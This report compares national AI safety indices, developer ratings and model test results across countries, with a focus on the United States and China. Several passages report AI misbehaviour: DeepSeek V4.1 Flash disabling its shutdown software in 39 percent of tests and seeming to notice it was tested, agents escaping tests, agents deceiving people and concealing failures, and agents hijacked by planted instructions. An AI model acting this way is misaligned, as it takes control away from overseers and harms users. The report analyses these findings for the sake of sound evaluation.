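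The OECD (2026) has since published its own composite index, the OECD.AI Index, to track how governments carry out its recommendation on AI.

### The World Internet Conference assessment

In November 2026 a team led by Yi Zeng, chief scientist of the AGILE Index, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge published an assessment without country totals. It is part of *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation headquartered in Beijing.

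The team assessed how ready 24 countries are to deal with the risks of frontier AI. Thirteen are high-income, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany and Italy. Eight are upper-middle-income, including China and Brazil. The other three are Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

For each country, the researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions, called tertiary indicators, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The answers on laws and institutions describe the situation on 31 August 2026. For actions such as penalties and emergency exercises, the researchers looked for records from January 2024 onwards. They did not treat adopting a rule as proof that anyone had carried it out.

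The 130 questions belong to 22 secondary indicators. On each of these, a country receives a tier from S, the highest, through A, B and C to D. The researchers check the conditions for S first and then work down until the country qualifies. They don't add up the "yes" answers. The conditions for incident reporting are as follows:

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report, formal arrangements for sharing information, and a published record of handling a specific incident; also either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database |
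| A | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a published record of handling a specific incident |
| B | A channel, a duty or sharing arrangements; or both a record of handling an incident and an official response to a listed one |
| C | A record of handling an incident, or an official response to a listed one |
| D | Does not meet the conditions for C |

A country with only the three items required for tier A gets an A. A country with five of the six items, lacking only a legal duty to report, gets a B, though it would rank higher in a simple count. The team's rule makes sense if voluntary reporting can't replace a legal duty, since the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer. But the team had to make that judgement, just as the builder of an ordinary index has to choose weights.

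In its charts, the team counts tiers S and A together as "relatively stable arrangements". Six of the 24 countries reached that level on incident reporting. The other eighteen may still have reporting rules, because a country that passed a reporting law in 2026 but had not yet published a record of handling an incident could get no more than a B.

The results vary considerably between the six dimensions:

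| Dimension | Assessments in tier S or A | Most widespread arrangement | Least widespread arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources and capacity to implement policy (7) |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Participation in international bodies (14) | Cross-border information sharing and exercises (7) |
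| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and safety commitments (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Risk mitigation and control of deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Permissions and responsibility for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open-source governance (5) |

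Most of these governments find it easier to set standards and join international bodies than to control how companies deploy AI. Sixteen of the 24 have stable arrangements for spotting risks, but only about 40 percent have them for responding to an incident and learning from it. High-income countries are better prepared overall than the other two income groups, which are at similar levels. However, the lowest-income group has only three countries, so a change in one country's tier can shift the group's result on an indicator by 33 percentage points.

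Because the assessment gives no totals, a government can't use a good record on standards to hide weak incident reporting. Readers also can't tell from it which country is best prepared overall, and the team warns against using it as a ranking. The assessment still does some averaging, since the 51 percent figure for institutions gives equal weight to four indicators, from standards to staffing and budgets.

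### When missing evidence becomes a low score

In the World Internet Conference assessment, "no" means that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. They acknowledge that an arrangement may exist even if they didn't find it, but the answer still counts as "no" under the tier rules. Because a "yes" to almost any question improves a country's standing, missed evidence would tend to make a country look less prepared than it is.

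Tier rules that require several items at once magnify this effect. Suppose a country has all three items needed for an A on incident reporting, and researchers have a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all three is about 73 percent. If the government publishes less, or publishes in a language the researchers read poorly, the chance for each item might fall to 70 percent, and the chance of an A would fall to about 34 percent. If the researchers averaged the three answers instead, the country's expected score would fall only from 0.9 to 0.7.

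The rule that missing evidence counts as "no" holds every government to the same burden of proof, and the researchers recorded each document's title, date and web address so others can check their work. They could hardly have credited governments for arrangements that are not public. But the rule is less fair to a government that handles incident reports confidentially, which it may have good reason to do.

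Oxford Insights has a similar problem ranking China. Iida and colleagues write that limited transparency and restricted access to data probably make China's position too low. They don't say how much higher it should be, and other countries with closed governments might ask to be moved up too.

Local researchers can reduce the language problem. The Global Center on AI Governance used one expert per country, who could presumably find documents that a foreign team would miss. But one expert may accept a vague strategy as a "framework" where another would not, and with only one expert per country, this can look like a difference between the countries themselves. A central team would apply its rules more consistently but would probably read fewer of the languages.

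Some builders estimate the missing values instead. Zeng and colleagues used a country's past performance and the correlations between indicators. *Data Critique*, a page hosted by the University of California, Los Angeles, describes what appears to be an earlier edition of the Oxford Insights index. For most indicators with gaps, its builders gave a country the average of other countries in its region and income group. They left out countries, including North Korea and Monaco, that had data for less than half of the indicators. Estimates let builders cover more countries, and may be more accurate than counting missing values as zero. But group averages also make a country look typical of its group, which hides any differences the index is meant to measure.

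### Shared laws and national income

The World Internet Conference team counted directly applicable EU regulations separately for France, Germany and Italy. This describes each country correctly, but it is less suitable for counting how many governments have adopted a policy independently. If all three were among the six countries with stable incident reporting, the share would be 6 out of 24, or 25 percent. Counting the EU as one jurisdiction would make it 4 out of 22, or 18 percent.

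The same issue affects rankings. Eleven of the top fifteen countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI are EU members. Shared legislation may explain part of their high placement, in which case the ranking contains fewer separate examples of good policy than it seems to.

The team also let researchers count state and provincial rules if they noted where the rules applied. California's law could therefore improve the American result, although it doesn't bind developers in every state. Leaving it out would have made it look as if the largest American frontier developers had no binding safety duties.

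General data protection and cybersecurity rules don't count towards the World Internet Conference's questions on rules and duties unless they mention AI. The UK's duty to report personal data breaches, for example, would not qualify even when an AI system caused the breach. Nearly every country has some general law that could apply to AI, so counting such laws would make the answers almost meaningless. But excluding them puts countries that rely on existing regulators, such as the UK, at a disadvantage.

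Income makes the rankings harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues found that countries with a higher gross domestic product (GDP) per person generally had higher AGILE scores. High-income countries averaged 58 points on governance instruments and 48 on AI development, compared with 38 and 24 for middle-income countries. Richer governments can pay for regulators and testing, but they can also afford better websites and more translations, which make their policies easier to find. Index builders strengthen the correlation further when they fill in missing data with the averages of countries at similar incomes.

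The AGILE team's use of incident records has the opposite effect. Middle-income countries scored slightly better on the governance environment, 72 points to 71, which the team attributes to lower exposure to AI risks. Some of these countries may have fewer incidents because they use less AI, while others may just have fewer journalists and researchers recording them.

Whether to adjust for income depends on the question. An index of how well countries protect their residents shouldn't adjust for it, because people get no protection from a testing programme their government can't afford. Comparing countries within income groups is better for finding out which governments make good use of limited resources. Income doesn't fully determine scores, though. Brazil scored 63.3 in the Global Index on Responsible AI, well above the United States, Japan and Australia.

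### Builders with a national stake

The AGILE Index received money from a Chinese national science programme and from Beijing's municipal government, and it ranks China first. That is a reason to examine its indicators closely, but it doesn't prove bias. The same project ranked the United States first a year earlier, and it explains the American fall by citing a real event, the repeal of an executive order. How much that repeal should lower a country's score is more open to dispute, since the companies' own testing may have continued unchanged.

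Chinese institutions also dominate the writing group of the World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as foreign organisations such as the British Standards Institution. The Chinese system benefits particularly from the rule that a country without a scheme for registering AI systems or algorithms can't get more than a C for tracking and auditing AI, however many audits its regulators carry out. The rule is defensible, since regulators have trouble inspecting systems they don't know about. Other questions favour China's rivals, such as those that draw on membership and joint tests in the international network of AI safety institutes, which China has not joined. There are also no country totals, so the builders have no overall ranking to bias.

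Index builders elsewhere also have interests in how countries rank. Canadian and British public bodies helped pay for the Global Index on Responsible AI, which ranked the UK seventh and Canada ahead of the United States. But South Africa, where the index's builder is based, scored below the global average. Oxford Insights works for many of the governments it ranks, which gives it a commercial interest in their goodwill. If a builder publishes the scores for each indicator, readers can check for favouritism by recalculating the ranking without the indicators that most benefit the builder's country or clients.

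### Whether the indices agree

Puerta Pereira compares how the indices work but deliberately leaves out their results. The published scores allow a rough comparison of two of them, the Global Index on Responsible AI and Oxford Insights' ranking. Only six countries are in the top fifteen of both: France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and the UK. The United States is first in Oxford Insights' ranking but no higher than 21st in the Global Index. China is eighth in Oxford Insights' ranking and first in the AGILE Index, but no higher than 28th in the Global Index.

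The Global Center on AI Governance's press release gives scores for 24 countries, the leaders in each region. For these countries, the rank correlation between the Center's scores and Oxford Insights' overall ranking is about 0.41, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Using only Oxford Insights' Governance pillar raises it to about 0.54, so some of the disagreement comes from the infrastructure and industry scores in Oxford Insights' total. The correlation might well be higher across all the countries that both indices cover, since many poorer countries probably score low on both.

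Even on governance, some indices differ widely. Kyrgyzstan ranks second in Asia in the Global Index on Responsible AI, ahead of South Korea, but on Oxford Insights' Governance pillar it scores 31 to South Korea's 91. The two teams used different indicators, evidence and periods, and the totals don't show which of these caused the gap. To find out, someone would have to compare the two teams' answers for both countries, indicator by indicator.

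## Comparing what developers do in different countries

Country indices mostly measure laws and institutions, which may have little effect on how a company tests and releases its models. Some researchers therefore assess the companies or their products directly. To compare countries this way, an analyst has to choose which companies to include, assign each one to a country, and summarise the results for each country, even though its companies may behave very differently. Any of these choices can change the result because so few companies develop frontier models.

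### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, of which five are American, three Chinese and one French. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chose them partly by their April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of models. It also looked for continued investment in frontier models and wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition.

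The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026, using companies' documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Z.ai and all the American companies except xAI answered. The staff couldn't verify what companies said about themselves, so they assumed official reports were true.

Seven experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew well. They judged companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, but decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. Counting an A as 4 and an F as 0, the institute averaged their grades into domain scores, then averaged those into an overall score. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether Yi Zeng, the only panellist based in China, judged Chinese companies differently from the other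 six.

| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
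| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Risk assessment" covers a company's tests for dangerous capabilities and its use of outside testers. "Current harms" covers benchmark results, safeguards, privacy, real incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and "governance" includes whistleblower protection.

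All five American companies had published a frontier safety framework, and none of the other four had. The American frameworks varied a lot in quality. The panel considered Anthropic's the most detailed, while xAI's had no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about whether to release a model. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

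### From companies to countries

The institute doesn't publish country averages, but its scores average 1.78 for the American companies and 0.74 for the Chinese ones. Mistral, the only French company scored, received 0.33. The American and Chinese scores overlap somewhat, since the American company xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are Chinese. Someone worried mainly about each country's least careful developer would find little difference between the United States and China, since xAI scored 0.65 and DeepSeek 0.47.

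A single company affects a country's average more when the country has few companies. If the institute added a second French company with a score of 1.33, France's average would rise to 0.83, above China's, whereas adding an American company with the same score would move the American average by less than 0.1. Leaving out DeepSeek, which the institute kept as an exception, would raise the Chinese average to about 0.88. Counting Google DeepMind as British, because its head office is in London, would put the United Kingdom ahead of all the other countries, with an average based on one company.

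One of the five American companies, one of the three Chinese companies and the only European company, Mistral, received failing grades. The institute concludes from this that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", but the grades don't show that the regions are equally weak. The institute also contrasts the EU's lead in regulation with Mistral's last place. One company's result can't show whether European law works, and the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

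The grades also cover only leading companies. A country's smaller developers may have no safety staff, or their models may be too weak to need many precautions. The institute didn't grade state-backed laboratories either. One of them, Shanghai AI Laboratory, resembles American and British evaluators in the risks it studies and the methods it uses, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

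The American lead is much larger where the panel relied mostly on companies' own documents than where it could also look at how models perform and what has happened to users. If the letter grades are converted back to points, the American average is higher than the Chinese one by about 1.8 points on risk assessment and 1.5 on safety frameworks, but by only about 0.1 on current harms. These figures are rough because each letter covers a range of scores.

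The near tie on current harms doesn't prove that Chinese products are as safe as American ones. The panel marked down American companies for harms that had become public, such as the sexualised images made with Grok and the lawsuits over users' suicides. Similar harms may be less likely to reach the courts or the press in China.

### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines products rather than companies. It documents 30 prominent AI agents as of 31 December 2025, with up to 45 pieces of information about each from public sources. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of them sent substantive comments.

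Companies incorporated in Delaware developed 13 of the agents, and companies incorporated in China developed five. The team found a safety framework for only one of the five Chinese agents. Two native Chinese speakers checked the search for safety frameworks, so a language barrier probably doesn't explain the result. The team warns that the developers' compliance "may simply not be documented publicly", so they write "None found" where they saw no public information and "None" only where they confirmed absence.

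One in five is 20 percent, but five agents reveal very little about Chinese developers in general. An exact 95 percent confidence interval shows how little. It excludes any underlying rate p that would make a result this high, or this low, less than 2.5 percent likely. Its two limits solve these equations:

Lower limit: 1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.005

Upper limit: (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.716

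The left side of the first equation is the probability that at least one of five agents has a framework, and the left side of the second is the probability that at most one does. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 percent. Even this range assumes that the five agents were drawn independently and at random, and they were not. A claim about only these five agents has no sampling error, and the only doubt is whether the team missed anything.

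It is also unclear whether the Chinese agents differ from the rest. Of all 30 agents, the team found that 15 refer to a safety framework and 10 have no documentation of one, which leaves five in neither group. If those five count as having no framework, a random draw of five agents from the 30 would include at most one with a framework about 16 percent of the time, so the Chinese result could easily be chance. If they count as having one, the probability falls to about 3 percent.

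The index's selection rules also make countries harder to compare. An agent could qualify if enough people searched for it on Google, but few people in mainland China use Google, so a popular Chinese product might have to qualify in another way, such as through its developer having signed a safety pledge. That may make safety frameworks look more common than they are, since companies that sign pledges are probably more likely to write frameworks. Some companies also have several agents in the index. OpenAI has at least three, so its framework may be counted several times in the American total.

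According to Staufer and colleagues, Z.ai is the only Chinese company with a framework. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Z.ai. The two groups most likely used different definitions. Staufer and colleagues accept broad policies such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, while the institute looks for a full policy on frontier risks. Under the institute's stricter definition, the Chinese count might be zero out of five, with an interval from 0 to 52 percent.

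### Chinese practice outside the published record

In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that the company published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and had vetted security partners evaluate it before releasing the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic impose longer-lasting limits by requiring organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

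The delay happened too late to be included in the institute's index, and it wouldn't have shown up in a count of published frameworks anyway. But with a published framework, outsiders would have known in advance what would trigger a delay and whether any test result would stop the release altogether.

In October 2026, *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's newsletter on Chinese companies and regulators, reported on curbs on using Moonshot AI's Kimi models for offensive hacking. In the AI Agent Index, Moonshot AI had only one of eight safety fields filled, making it one of the two developers with the least public safety information. Either Moonshot AI has become more careful since the index was compiled, or the index missed precautions it was already taking.

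Information about a company's organisation can also be misleading. ByteDance has formed a top-level department for AI data and safety, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). But the work TechNode describes is mostly finding, generating and cleaning data and checking its quality. An index builder who gave a point for having a safety department would have to decide whether this one qualifies.

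Further evidence comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank that also helps write technical standards. In July 2025 it released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that CAICT's tests have identified high risks but that most of the reported results are anonymous. CAICT also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to AI Safety in China. Anonymous results can support a claim about Chinese models as a group, but not a grade for any one company.

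### Who has signed which commitments

Voluntary commitments look easier to compare because a company has either signed or not. The table uses the signatories of the Seoul commitments as of early 2025 and of the EU Code of Practice as of August 2025.

| Commitment | American signatories | Chinese signatories | French signatories | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, May 2024) | 11, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | Z.ai (then called Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.AI | Mistral | Set thresholds for severe risks and publish a safety framework |
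| EU Code of Practice | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and others; xAI signed only the safety chapter | None | Mistral and Pleias | Meet the AI Act's duties in an agreed way |
| China's AI Safety Commitments (December 2024) | None | 17, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | None | Test models, maintain safety teams, protect data and be more transparent |

Five companies from Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also signed the Seoul commitments. The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated the Chinese commitments, China Daily reports. Thirteen Chinese companies have since signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, which the Alliance also organised, according to AI Safety in China.

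The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks by February 2025. Seven of them are in the AI Safety Index, and by the institute's count, the five American companies had published theirs by June 2026, but Mistral and Z.ai had not. Z.ai is the only Chinese signatory in the sample, so China's compliance rate is 0 percent by this count but would be 100 percent under the broader definition that Staufer and colleagues used.

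Besides publishing a framework, the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. A comparison that counted only frameworks would show the American companies in full compliance.

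Signing the EU Code is weak evidence of careful practice. Mistral signed it and came last in the AI Safety Index, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. The AI Act still applies to Meta despite its refusal.

Much less is known about whether companies keep the Chinese commitments, partly because CAICT names so few of the companies it tests. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators in the institute's AI Safety Index concern voluntary cooperation, but none covers the Chinese commitments. A company that signed only those would get no direct credit under these indicators, which cover the Seoul commitments, the EU Code, reporting to the G7, the institute's own survey and a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe.

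### Whether published frameworks measure safety

Critics of these comparisons can argue that published frameworks reflect a Western custom of explaining safety policies to the public. A Chinese company that assesses a chatbot's risks sends the results to the Cyberspace Administration and has less reason to publish them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that differences in regulation may help explain why Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments, and it gave its panel a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain.

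The case for crediting only published policies is that outsiders can check them. The panel noticed the retreat from pause pledges because the companies had written them down. If a company shows its policy only to a regulator, the public can't tell whether the policy is good or whether the company has abandoned it.

But companies with good documents don't always act on them. The panel thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest overall scores, yet both later disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests. Other developers may have had similar incidents and failed to notice or report them, so an index that lowered a company's grade for every incident it disclosed would reward companies for not disclosing them.

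Whether private duties should count depends on what they cover. China's filing tests focus on content, so passing them is weak evidence that a company checks whether its models could help with biological weapons or escape human control. According to the institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses such frontier risks. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the regulatory environment, so the panel seems to have given them some credit for regulation already.

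The same treatment would have to apply to any safety reports that Mistral gives the AI Office and to the risk summaries that large developers send to California, which may also stay confidential. An analyst could record published policies, duties to a regulator and missing evidence separately, and then compare developers both with and without those duties.

American companies would still lead under generous assumptions about the work Chinese companies don't disclose. If every Chinese company received the average American grade on both risk assessment and safety frameworks, China's overall average would rise from 0.74 to about 1.3, still well below the American 1.78. Part of the remaining gap comes from information sharing, where a company can't earn credit for work it keeps private.

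## Comparing how models from different regions behave in tests

Anyone with access to a model can test it without relying on its developer's documents, so a company that publishes little can still get a good result. But to support a claim such as "Chinese models are less safe than American ones", testers need to compare models of similar age and capability on the same tasks, in the same languages, and with comparable safeguards in place. They also need to test models from enough separate developers to avoid mistaking one company's habits for a national pattern.

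Comparing models on safety requires a specific definition of "safe." A model may refuse a plain request for instructions for making a weapon but comply when the user rewords it. The same model, running as an agent, may follow malicious instructions hidden in an email. Testers measure these behaviors separately, and a country's models can do well on one and badly on another.

### A Chinese benchmark for schools

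*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for use in education, three American and six Chinese. The team works at Chinese universities and Shanghai AI Laboratory. ELBench's safety module has 1,000 items, including 250 requests that a model should refuse, 250 harmful requests that a teacher should redirect constructively, and 100 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its rules. The table gives each model's success rate on these three groups, in percent.

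| Model | Country | Refusal | Redirection | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-InnoSpark | China | 99.7 | 99.3 | 72.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 99.0 | 98.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 97.0 | 99.3 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 94.7 | 97.3 | 43.0 |
| InnoSpark-235B | China | 75.4 | 90.0 | 56.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | China | 61.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 50.4 | 98.0 | 90.2 |
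| Gemini 3.5 Flash | US | 42.0 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | US | 39.5 | 100 | 100 |

Four of the six Chinese models refused 94.7 to 99.7 percent of the requests they should refuse, while the American models refused 39.5 to 50.4 percent. All nine models answered nearly all of another 250 questions that look sensitive but are harmless, so the Chinese models weren't refusing everything.

The jailbreak results are quite different, and the developer's country is a poor guide to how well a model resisted. GPT-5.4 resisted every attempt and Claude resisted 90.2 percent, while five of the Chinese models resisted between 43 and 73 percent. But ByteDance's Doubao did as well as GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini did worse than every Chinese model except DeepSeek V4 Pro.

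The Chinese models' lead on the whole safety module depends partly on how many items are in each of its five groups. Refusal items make up a quarter of the score and jailbreak items a tenth. DeepSeek V4 Pro leads Claude by 7.6 points with this weighting, but would lead by only 1.2 points if all five groups counted equally.

Jiang and colleagues also divided the refusal requests into two kinds. "Region-specific" requests concern state governance, core values, and ethnic and religious content, on which the right answer depends on the jurisdiction. "Universal-harm" requests concern privacy, illegal activity and dangerous instructions. The team then calculated a difference-in-differences, which shows how much larger the Chinese lead is on one kind of request than on the other:

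D = (C₁ − U₁) − (C₂ − U₂)

Chinese models refuse more often than American ones, and the gap is an estimated 28.9 percentage points larger on region-specific requests than on universal harms (95 percent confidence interval 18.8 to 38.5). Across all refusal requests, the Chinese average is about 44 points higher. If the two kinds of request were equally common, the gap would be about 58 points on region-specific requests and 29 on universal harms.

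Much of the gap therefore comes from the Chinese models following Chinese content rules, which a school in Ohio would probably not count as safety. The rest is harder to dismiss because the Chinese models also refused more requests that nearly any school would want refused. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two groups of developers focus their safety work on different things.

The team calculated the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling the requests while keeping the same nine models. The interval therefore shows how much the estimate might change with different requests, but not with different developers.

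### American government evaluations

The American centre now called CAISSI began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025, when it was called CAISI. It started with DeepSeek, then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI, 2025) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards in more detail.

| Published | Chinese models | American comparison models | Subjects | Finding on capability |
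|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capability, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Best American model ahead on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Capability, censorship, adoption | Best Chinese model at release, but behind leading American ones |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Capability, cost | About eight months behind |
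| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and several versions of Opus | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | Similar to GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier |

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models much less secure than the American models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average twelve times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

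All three Chinese models in the evaluation came from DeepSeek, so the results can't support a claim about Chinese developers in general, let alone all foreign developers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick nonetheless cited the evaluation as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The GLM-5.2 results are more mixed. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. Automated attacks tailored to the model took longer to succeed than they did against other open-weight models, though American closed models resisted them for longer. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that required it to develop an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models and fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI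 tested.

GLM-5.2 may refuse the short requests because they state a malicious purpose, while the exploit tasks don't. This weakness may not be specific to Chinese models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that Scale AI ran on about 30 frontier models. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

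How much a model's failure to refuse matters also depends on its capability. A model that always tries to help but often fails may be less useful to an attacker than a more capable one whose safeguards occasionally let a request through. On ExploitBench, a test of developing software exploits, GLM-5.2 captured 21.4 percent of the available targets, compared with 38.1 percent for Opus 4.8 and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this test to measure what they could do.

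In July 2026, the British and American institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3, then Moonshot AI's latest model, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Shen notes that the American models are unnamed, so readers can't check how old they are or whether the public can use them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development.

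Critics have mostly disputed CAISI's findings on capability. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a widening gap between the US and China, whereas Artificial Analysis's index shows a fairly steady one. The model was only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, compared with eight months on CAISI's.

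CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results and included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on, which makes it harder to accuse CAISI of picking the results it liked. The list may still give too much weight to hacking and software engineering, where American models have a particularly large lead.

### Whether Chinese and American evaluators agree

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several scenarios, including blackmail and access to dangerous tools. It still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests after a warning of imminent shutdown. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the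 figure fell to 2 percent.

The reported results cover only DeepSeek's models, so they can't show whether American models would have behaved better. But Fangcun and CAISI agree that Chinese models differ considerably from one another and that newer ones can be safer. CAISI's 2025 results for DeepSeek are therefore weak evidence about a Chinese model released in late 2026.

ELBench and CAISI both found DeepSeek models easier to jailbreak than leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and both found that a GLM model refuses most openly malicious requests. They differ on dangerous information. Compared with the American models, the Chinese models in ELBench refused more universal-harm requests, but GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions in CAISI's tests. The reason may be that the questions were different, since a model trained to refuse a pupil's obviously dangerous request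 can still answer a specialist's question about a pathogen.

A joint test could settle some of these disagreements. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led a World Internet Conference report that calls for governments and other institutions to coordinate model evaluations so that the results are comparable. For now, the international network of safety institutes runs joint tests without China.

Counting published problems doesn't settle the comparison either. By September 2026, Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Reuters found no evidence that such agents had escaped their operators' control on their own, as agents at American companies had. An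 analyst who counted worrying studies could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who counted real escapes, and both counts depend on who looks for problems and who discloses them.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". That is possible, so a good test result can't prove that a model is safe, but this is true of models from any country. Fangcun noticed that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

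### Two studies with region as a variable

Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, tested statistically for a regional difference among four models. Two came from Western developers, Meta in the United States and Mistral in France, and two from the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Hung asked the models for figures such as the number of AI publications in a given country and year, and counted a confident answer as fabricated if it was off by more than 10 percent.

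The odds ratio for developer origin was 1.003, with a p-value of 0.941. An odds ratio of 1 means that the two groups have the same odds of fabricating an answer, and a p-value this high means that there is no evidence of a difference in the data.

Individual models differed much more than the regional averages. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fabricated 85.1 percent of its answers and Mistral Large 3 fabricated 61.2 percent, the highest and lowest rates in the study. Alibaba's Qwen3 (73.5 percent) and DeepSeek V3 (67.3 percent) came in between. The Western average therefore combines two companies' models with rates 24 points apart. Western models would have looked clearly worse than the Chinese ones if Hung had tested only Meta's, and better if Hung had tested only Mistral's.

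Hung's result doesn't prove that region makes no difference. The study has 35,880 answers, but they come from the models of only four developers. It also measures factual reliability, which matters to someone using a model for research but is weak evidence of whether the model would help with a cyberattack.

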